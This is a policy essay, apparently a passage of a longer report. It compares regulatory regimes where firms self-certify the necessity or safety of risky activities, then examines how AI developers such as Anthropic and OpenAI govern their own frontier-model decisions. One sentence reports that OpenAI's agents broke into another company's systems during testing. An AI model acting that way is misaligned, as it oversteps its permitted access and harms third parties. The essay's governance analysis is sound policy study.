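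If the applicant can't show that it adequately controls the risk, the Commission may authorise the use only if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. As written, this rule is stricter than a necessity test, because a use with no alternative can still fail. But by early 2021 the Commission had rejected few of almost 200 applications, according to *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission* (Hunter, 2021), an article published by a federation of environmental groups.

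One reason is probably that companies with an easy substitute don't apply. The Commission's method also made refusals unlikely, as a dispute over two paint pigments showed.

In 2013 the company DCC Maastricht applied to sell yellow and red lead chromate pigments for six uses, including paint for steel bridges and road markings. These pigments can cause cancer and harm human reproduction. During the review, two member states and Norway said they did not use lead chromates in yellow road markings, and one of the two member states had banned that use 20 years earlier. One participant in the public consultation said that alternatives were available, under certain conditions, for every use in the application. The member states nevertheless backed the authorisation by 23 votes to three.

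In 2016, after nearly three years of outside review, the Commission allowed use of the pigments, but only where their performance was "necessary for the intended use" and nothing else could achieve it. In effect, it left paint makers and other users to judge for themselves whether they met this condition, and they had to send the agency detailed proof of their need by the following June.

Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2019. The European Court of Justice upheld that result in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). The applicant has to show that no suitable alternative exists, and if it fails, the Commission must refuse. The Commission objected that this demanded impossible certainty. The judges replied that negligible doubts were acceptable, but that the Commission had to settle whether a suitable alternative existed before it authorised the use. Telling companies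 to use the pigments only when necessary was not a real restriction, because the law already required this.

The Commission conceded that alternatives were on the market but said it would not accept any loss of performance. The court held that such a threshold would be unlawful because it would prevent companies from replacing almost anything. A paint that fades slightly sooner, for example, may still be a suitable alternative.

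The Commission had also been asking a narrower question than the law required. Its note *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) acknowledges that before the General Court's ruling, the Commission did not consider whether suitable alternatives were available in general. A company that sells only one pigment may truthfully say it has no alternative of its own, even if its customers could buy a safer paint from a rival. The rival also has a reason to tell the reviewer about that paint. In the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), which welcomed the ruling, an agency officer pointed out that the ruling helped companies already developing safer alternatives.

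### A use broad enough to hide the alternatives

Chromium trioxide, which is also carcinogenic, is used to harden metal and protect it from corrosion. In 2020 the Commission authorised it for a group of companies, and one of the authorised uses covered surface treatment in architecture, car making, metal finishing and general engineering. The problem of the stated purpose recurs here, because when a use is that broad, an applicant can almost always point to some product that has no substitute.

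The European Parliament challenged the authorisation. In 2023 the court annulled most of it because the risk assessment was inadequate and the information on alternatives was deficient, according to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023).

The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) sets out what applicants must now do. They must describe the use precisely enough for a meaningful comparison, without phrases such as "various items". They must also justify each function they need from the substance and how well it has to perform. If they say customers would reject a substitute, they need solid evidence that they tried to persuade those customers. The Commission checked its pending applications against these requirements and found that 12 fell short, mostly because the applicants had not justified the performance they asked for.

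The companies could still use chromium trioxide. Under REACH, a company that applies on time may continue its use until the Commission decides, and an annulment makes its application undecided again. The court kept the old authorisation in force for a year to give the Commission time. The Commission had not made a new decision when that year ended in April 2024, so use remained legal but the authorisation's conditions lapsed. The court had avoided this outcome for lead chromates by keeping the limits in force until a new decision. In May 2025 the Commission still had not replaced the chromium trioxide authorisation, and it said it was receiving far more applications than it could handle.

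The burden of proof has no effect until the reviewer decides, so an applicant that can't prove its case has little to fear from a slow review.

### PFAS in Maine

Since 1 January 2026, Maine has banned PFAS in several types of product, including cookware, cosmetics, dental floss, cleaning products and ski wax. The ban extends to most other products in 2032. A manufacturer can ask the state's environmental regulator to find that PFAS in its product is a "currently unavoidable use". The use must be "essential for health, safety and the functioning of society", and consumers must have no PFAS-free alternative (The Maine Wire, 2025).

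Manufacturers submitted 11 proposals by the June 2025 deadline. The regulator's staff recommended two of them (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *MDEP Receives 11 CUU Proposals for Products Containing Intentionally Added PFAS*), and the state adopted those two in October. Both are for components of cleaning product containers.

Cookware makers were among those refused, which is not surprising, because even if a non-stick pan were essential, a cook could use cast iron or stainless steel. Ski wax would probably be refused even if no other wax were as fast, because going slightly faster downhill isn't essential to society. Requiring that a use be essential lets a regulator refuse a claim because of its purpose, without first becoming an expert on substitutes.

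Two approvals out of 11 is a much lower share than in the other two systems, but the sample is tiny, and some of the companies with the strongest arguments were not in it. Carmakers had already persuaded legislators in 2024 to exclude vehicles and most of their parts from the law. The trade group Auto Innovators (2025) told the regulator that this change allowed PFAS in many parts whose performance is critical, which may be true, but the regulator never had to test that claim.

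Minnesota has a similar exemption but had no comparable record of decisions when Maine acted. Beveridge & Diamond's *Precedent to Be Set for State PFAS in Products Laws* predicted that Minnesota regulators would look to Maine's decisions as a precedent.

### Why the results differ

| | Methyl bromide | REACH | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove need | Requesting country | Applicant | Applicant |
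| Who reviews it | National agency, international experts, treaty members | Two expert committees, member states, Commission | State regulator and its board |
| How precise the claim is | Tonnes for a named crop and year | Often a broad group of uses, at least until 2023 | A type of product or component |
| How long permission lasts | One year | Several years | Until the regulator revokes it |
| If nobody decides in time | No new gas | Use continues | Sales stop |
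| Share allowed | 88% of American tonnage | All but a few applications by 2021 | 2 of 11 proposals |

The shares in the last row measure different things, so they can't rank the systems by strictness. A reviewer who grants every application but halves the quantities might do more good than one who refuses half the applications and grants the rest in full.

The claimant formally has the burden of proof in all three, so that rule can't explain the differences. Expertise doesn't explain them either. The EU had two specialist committees and still accepted claims that its courts found unproven, while Maine's much smaller staff refused most of the claims they reviewed. Maine's staff did have an easier job, because most people are more familiar with frying pans than with aircraft coatings.

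The precision of the request made more difference. A reviewer can reduce a request for 39.2 tonnes, and if the request names a crop, she can look up how growers elsewhere manage without the gas. The Commission could not easily do either for a single use that ranged from buildings to cars.

Expiry probably mattered most. An American grower had to justify methyl bromide again every year, and the United States had to report what it had used and what was left over. A company with a multi-year authorisation can put off looking for a substitute. Maine's permissions have no fixed end, although Trinity Consultants' *Maine DEP Proposes Rule to Define “Currently Unavoidable Uses” of PFAS* notes that the rule provides for periodic review. That will work only if the regulator carries out the reviews.

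### Exaggerated claims or better technology

The fall in American requests doesn't prove that the early ones were exaggerated. Growers may have needed 10,000 tonnes in 2005 and much less ten years later, because by then they had better films and other fumigants. The request for 2006 covered 17 types of user and the request for 2017 covered one, a fall the EPA credits to progress in developing alternatives.

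The cut in the first year is a better measure of exaggeration, since technology had no time to change between the request and the decision. The members approved 11% less than the United States asked for in 2005. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives a lower figure for the original request, which would make the cut only about 5%. Either cut is modest, and the committee could have been wrong about part of it.

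A comparison with Europe suggests that there was more room to cut. The EU requested 5,754 tonnes for 2005 and none for 2009, while the United States still requested almost 5,000 for 2009. Growers on both continents could read the same research and buy the same films. Their soils, pests and pesticide laws differ, so some of the American claims may have been sound, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

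Short permissions are useful whether the early claims were exaggerated or true, so someone designing a rule has less need to know which they were. Annual review gave the reviewers repeated chances to discover any exaggeration. If the claims were true at first and later became false, a permanent exemption would have kept allowing the gas after growers had stopped needing it.

### Refusing something people need

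Reviewers can also reject a necessity claim that is true. Some aircraft parts may need chromium trioxide, and a substitute coating that corrodes early could endanger passengers. A grower who can no longer use her only effective fumigant may lose her farm. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody files an accident report when a product disappears from the market.

The methyl bromide rule for 2016 provides a little evidence about this. The EPA had rejected more than a dozen groups of users and asked the public for comments, including on any emergency that might require the gas. The only party to comment wanted stricter limits, and nobody described an emergency. Growers in serious trouble would probably have said something, although some may have given up after the EPA's rejection letters or already changed crops.

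The EPA also left room for doubt. It thought ham producers might still have no feasible alternative after 2016, so it let them keep using leftover gas but did not allow new production for them. The European court's approach similarly lets an applicant insist on a high level of performance if it can justify it, which a maker of landing gear could do but a maker of garden gates could not.

Timing is harder to get right. Auto Innovators wants companies to be able to apply to Maine more than 36 months before a ban takes effect. This is reasonable because carmakers design their products years in advance, and a refusal three months before the ban would leave them no time to redesign a car. But a regulator that decides years ahead may approve a use for which someone invents a substitute two years later. The regulator could give a provisional answer early, then check shortly before the ban only for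 what has changed since.

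## Conditions under which self-assessment can be believed

The outside review of methyl bromide could take three years for a single round of claims. No regulator can review every factory, bank and food company that way, so regulators will keep relying on what companies report about themselves. In several industries, researchers have compared such reports with independent measurements, or compared companies that faced different rules. Most of these studies concern pollution or safety, so they are only indirect evidence about claims of necessity. But a manager who wants a clean pollution report has much the same reason to distort the facts as one who wants to keep a risky process.

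### Who chooses and pays the checker

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants, auditors and the state regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, and some auditors probably took no readings at all.

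Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to the audits and assigned about half of them at random to new rules:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and nothing from the plant.
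- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect anyone to check their work. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range in which a false reading passes without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

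The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about the plants the researchers assigned to them than about the plants that hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few plants under the old rules had extreme readings, and capping these shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mainly punished large violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity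 in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers changed everything at once, so they could not measure what each part contributed, but two findings suggest that the accuracy bonuses and surprise checks helped. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began, and auditors who had recently had a surprise check became more accurate at the plants that hired them. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have helped, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Their experiment lasted only two years, though, and auditors might eventually learn to collude with the engineers who check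 them.

This is the best available evidence that how a checker is hired affects what the checker reports. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. AI developers create the same conflict of interest when they choose and pay their own evaluators.

Claims that a risk is necessary are harder to check than measurements. An engineer can check a reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney ten days later, but a probe can't measure whether a safer process would have worked. A checker can still test parts of a necessity claim, for example by asking a supplier what the alternative costs or by repeating the trial in which it failed.

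### Whether an inspector is likely to come

American companies that find and report their own violations can get lower penalties from the EPA, much as Kaplow and Shavell's model recommends. Some plants go further and commit to policing themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones kept that commitment.

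Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Regulators tend to inspect the plants they distrust, which should have made this effect harder to find, so the true effect may be larger. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

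They also found that plants were more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that signs under threat may not intend to keep its promise. A regulator might therefore do best to inspect everyone often and leave the promise voluntary.

Self-policing has had successes. Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that plants that committed to it had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this for plants with clean records but none for plants with more troubled records. When judging whether a company will police itself effectively, its record is therefore a better guide than its promise.

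Regulators also inspected the self-policing plants less. If the plants are reliable, this saves money and lets inspectors go elsewhere. But close surveillance was one reason plants kept their promises, so rewarding every promise with fewer inspections may weaken the incentive to keep it.

The reward can be too generous in other ways. Toxic emissions fell in states that gave self-auditing companies limited relief from penalties, and rose in states that gave them sweeping immunity. Immunity removes the expected fine that deters cheating. Internal audits also don't guarantee compliance by themselves. Among hazardous-waste producers in Michigan, auditing had no significant influence on long-term compliance.

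### What happens to members who do nothing

An industry association can sometimes discipline its own members. The American chemical industry had a strong reason to try after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The public did not distinguish much between chemical companies, and the share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

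The chemical industry's main trade association launched a program called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members, about 180 firms, to join. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) reports that the program had six codes with more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company could in principle satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody from outside had to check it. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish each other.

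There were sensible arguments that a common code could work. Executives who meet regularly may be ashamed to lag behind their peers, companies can learn cheaper ways to cut pollution from one another, and engineers may come to share higher standards. But a company may join for the reputation and change nothing. King and Lenox add that the code can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell a careless company from a careful one when both have signed.

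The pessimists were right about pollution. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that members had improved significantly more slowly than the chemical industry as a whole. The comparison covered 1,500 companies and accounted for differences in plant size and products.

That comparison could mislead if the companies that joined already had the hardest problems. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It uses instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect a plant's pollution, and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the program.

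But the program seems to have made plants safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership cut the number of accidents by more than two-thirds. The codes, the trade association and the lack of sanctions were the same in both studies.

The most likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas air pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies therefore had their own reasons to use what they learned about preventing explosions. If this is right, a program's success in preventing accidents is little evidence of how honestly its members will treat a risk to strangers.

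King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American reactors and enforces its standards more strongly. The institute has twice given its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, and one of those plants had to shut down after the regulator's inspection. Responsible Care later became stricter too. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, it has required independent certification of all participants since 2005.

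### Whether the assessor is short of money

Banks allow an unusually clear test of how financial pressure affects self-assessment, because several banks often assess the same borrower when they share a single loan, called a syndicated loan. International rules let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. A bank must fund riskier loans with more capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money by reporting that a loan is safe.

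Banks in a loan syndicate lend to the same borrower, so their estimates of its risk should be similar. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. Poor models could explain random errors, but they would not obviously produce errors that favor the bank. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for lasting differences between banks, so it was not only due to some banks always being optimistic. It was stronger for large and risky loans, which tie up the most capital, and for opaque loans, which are hardest for a regulator to check.

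A bank that believes a borrower is risky will usually want a higher interest rate. Plosser and Santos found that poorly capitalized banks' risk estimates explained the interest rates on their loans less well than better-capitalized banks' estimates did, so they contained less information. A 2014 version of the study, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, reported that the estimated chance of default could differ by as much as one percentage point across a whole portfolio, for example between expecting 1 borrower in 100 to default and expecting 2.

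Stress across the whole financial system has a similar effect. Banks also estimate how much they could lose on the bonds, shares and currencies they trade. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) summarizes research by Begley and colleagues on large global banks before, during and after the financial crisis. The research found that banks under-reported these risks more when the system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

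A regulator can eventually compare a bank's estimate of its risk with its actual losses. If a bank reports that it will lose more than a certain amount on only one trading day in 100, the regulator can count the days when it did, and two or three a year would be normal. Jean-Edouard Colliard of the European Central Bank uses a theoretical model to argue that regulators could stop banks from choosing optimistic risk models by penalizing those that reported low risk and then suffered unusually large losses. He prefers this to a minimum capital requirement that ignores banks' risk models, because such a requirement makes the affected banks lend less, which raises interest rates and tempts other banks to adopt optimistic models.

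But a penalty has to be large enough to change behavior. Sizova (2022), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, collected data on when banks revised their risk models and found that actual penalties gave them only weak incentives to improve the models and did not deter misreporting.

A regulator who can examine only some self-assessments should therefore look at those from the companies least able to withstand an unfavorable finding. Even without a shortage of capital, a developer whose loan falls due next month or a laboratory whose grant is about to end would find it costly to conclude that its work is unnecessary.

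### Whether outsiders can see the claim

American food law lets manufacturers certify some ingredients themselves, although they judge safety rather than necessity. A new food additive needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless it is "generally recognized as safe" for its intended use. A manufacturer can make that finding itself without telling the FDA. Many notify the agency voluntarily, and it publishes their notices.

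Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 of these notices, from 1997 to 2012, in a 2013 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. In every case, the manufacturer employed or had helped to select whoever judged the additive's safety. The judge was an employee of the manufacturer in 22.4% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13.3%, and a panel of experts picked by the manufacturer or its consultant in 64.3%. At least one of the same ten experts sat on more than three-quarters of the panels.

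None of this shows that the additives were harmful, and experts on food chemicals may be scarce. The sample also omits every additive that a manufacturer never mentioned to the FDA. A company with a weak case has more reason not to tell the FDA, so the missing assessments may be worse. Neltner and colleagues found the conflicts of interest only because some manufacturers had disclosed their findings.

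In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore a rule that would end unannounced self-certification. Later that year the government's regulatory agenda listed a proposal to make the notices mandatory. Mandatory notice would let rivals, scientists and regulators find unsupported claims. It would not fix the problem that the Gujarat reform addressed, because manufacturers could still choose the experts.

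Disclosure is also no use unless someone reads what the company discloses. Gujarat's regulator received every audit report but gave them little more than a formal review because it believed so many were false.

### Plants that had to study their own alternatives

The most encouraging evidence comes from laws that required companies to look for alternatives but not to adopt them. Fourteen American states passed such laws, mostly around 1990, for plants that used toxic chemicals. A plant had to review its production processes and write a plan with goals and procedures for reducing its use or release of these chemicals. Massachusetts, for example, required a certified planner to sign the plan but did not require the plant to carry it out.

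*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare changes in these states with changes elsewhere. Toxic releases fell by nearly 30% more where plants had to make plans, and those plants were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The effect lasted about six years, which is consistent with plants finding the easy improvements early and then running out of them.

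The result is surprising because researchers in American animal laboratories also had to document a search for alternatives, and often did it badly. One difference is that a factory saves money by using less solvent. Its managers could therefore gain from finding an alternative that nobody had looked for, whereas a researcher who finds a substitute for her rabbits may have to redesign her experiment.

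A second reason is that no regulator was going to rule on the plant's conclusions. A company could admit that a cleaner process existed and still keep the old one, so it lost nothing by being honest. Under a necessity test, it would lose its permit by admitting this. Bennear's result is therefore good evidence for making companies study their alternatives, but weak evidence that regulators could believe the studies if a permit depended on them. A regulator might get more honest studies by requiring them years before any permit application.

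There are reasons to discount the estimate somewhat. States choose whether to pass environmental laws, and those that did may have been changing in other ways. Plants also report their own releases, and according to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Plants don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a threshold amount, so a small cut in use can remove a plant's entire release of that chemical from the data. Still, the same study found strong evidence that state planning programs and a 1990 federal law can affect toxic releases, which makes Bennear's result less likely to be a fluke.

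### Why failures are easier to find

Published accounts of self-assessment include more failures than successes, because when a company judges a risk correctly there is no lawsuit, congressional hearing or newspaper story, and few researchers would think to study the case.

Published studies can greatly overstate how often self-assessment fails. Suppose 100 of 1,000 self-assessment schemes fail. If researchers study half of the failures but only 2% of the successes, they will write about 50 failures and 18 successes. Readers would conclude that about three-quarters of the schemes fail, although only a tenth do.

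A scheme can also look successful because nobody has checked it, so an absence of scandal is reassuring only if someone was in a position to notice one. Anyone who relied on the Gujarat auditors' reports, for example, would have believed that 93% of the plants met the particle limit.

The best protection against selective evidence is a study that includes every case in a group, whatever the outcome. Bennear's sample was not limited to plants that had been in trouble, and Duflo and colleagues included all the eligible plants in their two regions. These studies deserve more weight than a collection of scandals, but researchers still choose where to look. Everyone involved distrusted the Gujarat audits before the experiment began, so the 29% rate of false readings should not be taken as typical of auditors elsewhere. The effect of the new rules is more likely than that rate to hold in other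 places, although it too could be smaller where auditors are already honest.

### How strong the evidence is for each condition

The studies support six conditions to different degrees. The table rates the evidence that each condition makes a self-assessment more accurate or reduces the harm.

| Condition | What it means for a necessity claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | The claimant neither chooses nor pays the person who checks | Strong: a randomized experiment, though it tested several changes together |
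| Credible penalty | Inspections are likely, and a false claim costs more than it gains | Fairly strong: several industries, but mostly without random assignment |
| Observable outcome | The claim contains predictions that someone else can measure | Moderate: the checks in Gujarat depended on it, but nobody has tested it separately |
| Written alternatives | The claimant records the options it studied and why it rejected them | Moderate: good results where no permit depended on the answer |
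| Disclosure | Rivals and critics can read the claim | Weak: it exposes conflicts of interest, but its effect on accuracy is less clear |
| Reversible harm | People can stop or repair the harm if the claim proves false | Theory only |

Reversibility should be one of the conditions, despite the lack of studies. A regulator who discovers that a bank underestimated its risks can demand more capital, and one who finds a false pollution reading can order the plant to install a filter. Inspections and penalties work through such corrections. If the first reliable sign of a false claim is a pandemic, later review comes too late, so an outsider has to examine the claim before the activity starts, even if the claimant has a spotless record.

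The conditions also depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues point out that choosing auditors at random does little good if the fee is too low to pay for an audit, and that surprise checks are a weak incentive if plants can still rehire the most lenient auditor. A company that meets only the easiest conditions, for example by publishing a long list of rejected alternatives that no independent party has examined, gives a regulator little more reason to believe it.

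## What AI developers are now allowed to decide for themselves

A company that builds a powerful AI model decides for itself whether the model is too dangerous to train, use or release. It also writes most of the rules for that decision. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models.

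Under these policies, a company mostly has to judge whether a risk is acceptable, not whether it is necessary. That is normal for products. A carmaker, for example, has to show that a new car is safe enough, but not that it is needed.

This justification works while the risk is low. A company that thinks the risk is high but wants to go ahead needs a different one. It usually argues that going ahead is necessary, for example because its rivals would build the model regardless or because the benefits are too great to give up.

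### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, governs these decisions through its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop and deploy. Afterwards, they normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board.

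Anthropic has to explain in its report whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". This goes beyond a necessity test by weighing the purpose against the harm, but Anthropic doesn't have to compare the model with less risky alternatives, such as a restricted release or a delay. Suppose a general release would bring benefits of 10 and an expected harm of 4, while a release to vetted customers would bring benefits of 9 and an expected harm of 1. The general release would pass Anthropic's test with a net benefit of 6, even though the restricted release would have a net benefit of 8.

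Most outside scrutiny comes late. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release, and if it starts using a model internally between reports, it explains the decision in the next one. When it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing, acknowledges that developing and testing models internally carries growing risks.

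Anthropic must get an external review if the trust asks for one. It must also get one if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. The company chooses the reviewers, but the trust has to approve them, and they can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and publish their disagreements, although a review that the trust requests may be private. This is better than the arrangement in Gujarat, where each plant hired its own auditor. However, the reviewers can't block anything, and their comments may arrive after the board has considered the report.

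Anthropic also wrote the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling is a demanding standard because, in Anthropic's example, a 9-fold yearly increase in the effective scale of AI development would have to become an 81-fold increase.

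In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model doesn't meet the threshold if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down by as much. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect progress that feeds on itself, but it requires someone to judge how fast research would have gone without AI. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already admitted that ruling out that a model had met an earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

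Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a second-hand Swedish account, reports that Anthropic's stock market listing documents now state that the company has met its threshold for accelerated AI development. If so, Anthropic can no longer heavily redact a report on a model that meets the threshold without an outside review.

### Who decides at OpenAI

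The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the company's own policy for severe risks in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject its recommendations and can also decide without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

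*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) separates what the policy demands of OpenAI from what it requests or allows. The paper finds that the policy requests some evaluations and demands none. This result comes partly from the paper's reasoning that the policy is only a PDF file, and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. The finding about the chief executive is more useful. He appoints the advisory group and sets the budget and staffing for the evaluations, so the people who might tell him to stop depend on him.

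OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI uses tests and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide for itself whether a model's remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. If the risk exceeds those levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model. If it decides to deploy, it writes down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification.

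Writing down those conditions is good practice, because someone can later check whether any of them has occurred. But the justification covers only the size of the risk. OpenAI doesn't have to explain what benefit the model brings or whether a safer model would do.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

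### How the frameworks compare with other industries

The broadest independent assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the AI company Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

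Aviation has had decades to develop its rules, so the low scores are partly due to AI being a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Governance is also where companies could most easily borrow from other industries.

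Several of the findings bear directly on self-certification:

- Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final decision.
- All twelve score below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. They often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them.
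- Eight of the twelve don't mention anything like an executive in charge of risk, and seven score zero on internal audit.
- Some companies have weakened their commitments over time without explaining why.

The scores measure what companies promise in their written policies, and a company may act more or less carefully than its policy requires. The assessment also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and OpenAI's governance framework. Even so, if a company promises only to do whatever it considers appropriate, an outsider can't show that it broke its promise.

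### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools or competitors' models already make possible. It is sensible to consider because if a chatbot repeats a dangerous recipe that is in every public library, taking the chatbot away protects hardly anyone.

The result depends on what the developer compares its model with. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year, and each new model raises it by a tenth of its current level. Every developer can truthfully say its model adds little to the existing risk, but after eight such releases the chance has more than doubled, to 2.1%.

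A fixed baseline stops each release from making the next one look harmless by comparison. When OpenAI judges whether a model could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons similarly refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

But they apply only to measuring what a model can do. When a company decides whether to go ahead, it may compare itself with its rivals as they are today. Suppose two companies have the same dangerous model, and the chance of a disaster is 5% if either or both release it. Each can correctly say that its release adds no risk, because the other will release anyway. If both rely on this argument, the world faces a 5% risk for which neither accepts responsibility. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could lower their standards together if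 they measure risk against each other.

Anthropic has unusually detailed rules for arguments based on marginal risk. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. These rules apply the most scrutiny where Anthropic could most easily excuse itself, but the board and the trust are both part of its own structure.

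### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model without them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's clause lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't increase.

If OpenAI applied that condition strictly, it could seldom use the clause. A second dangerous model nearly always adds some risk, because attackers can try it when the first refuses or its owner shuts it down. But OpenAI judges whether the condition is met. Coggins and colleagues concluded that the policy lets the chief executive deploy more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

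Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match those measures before going ahead.

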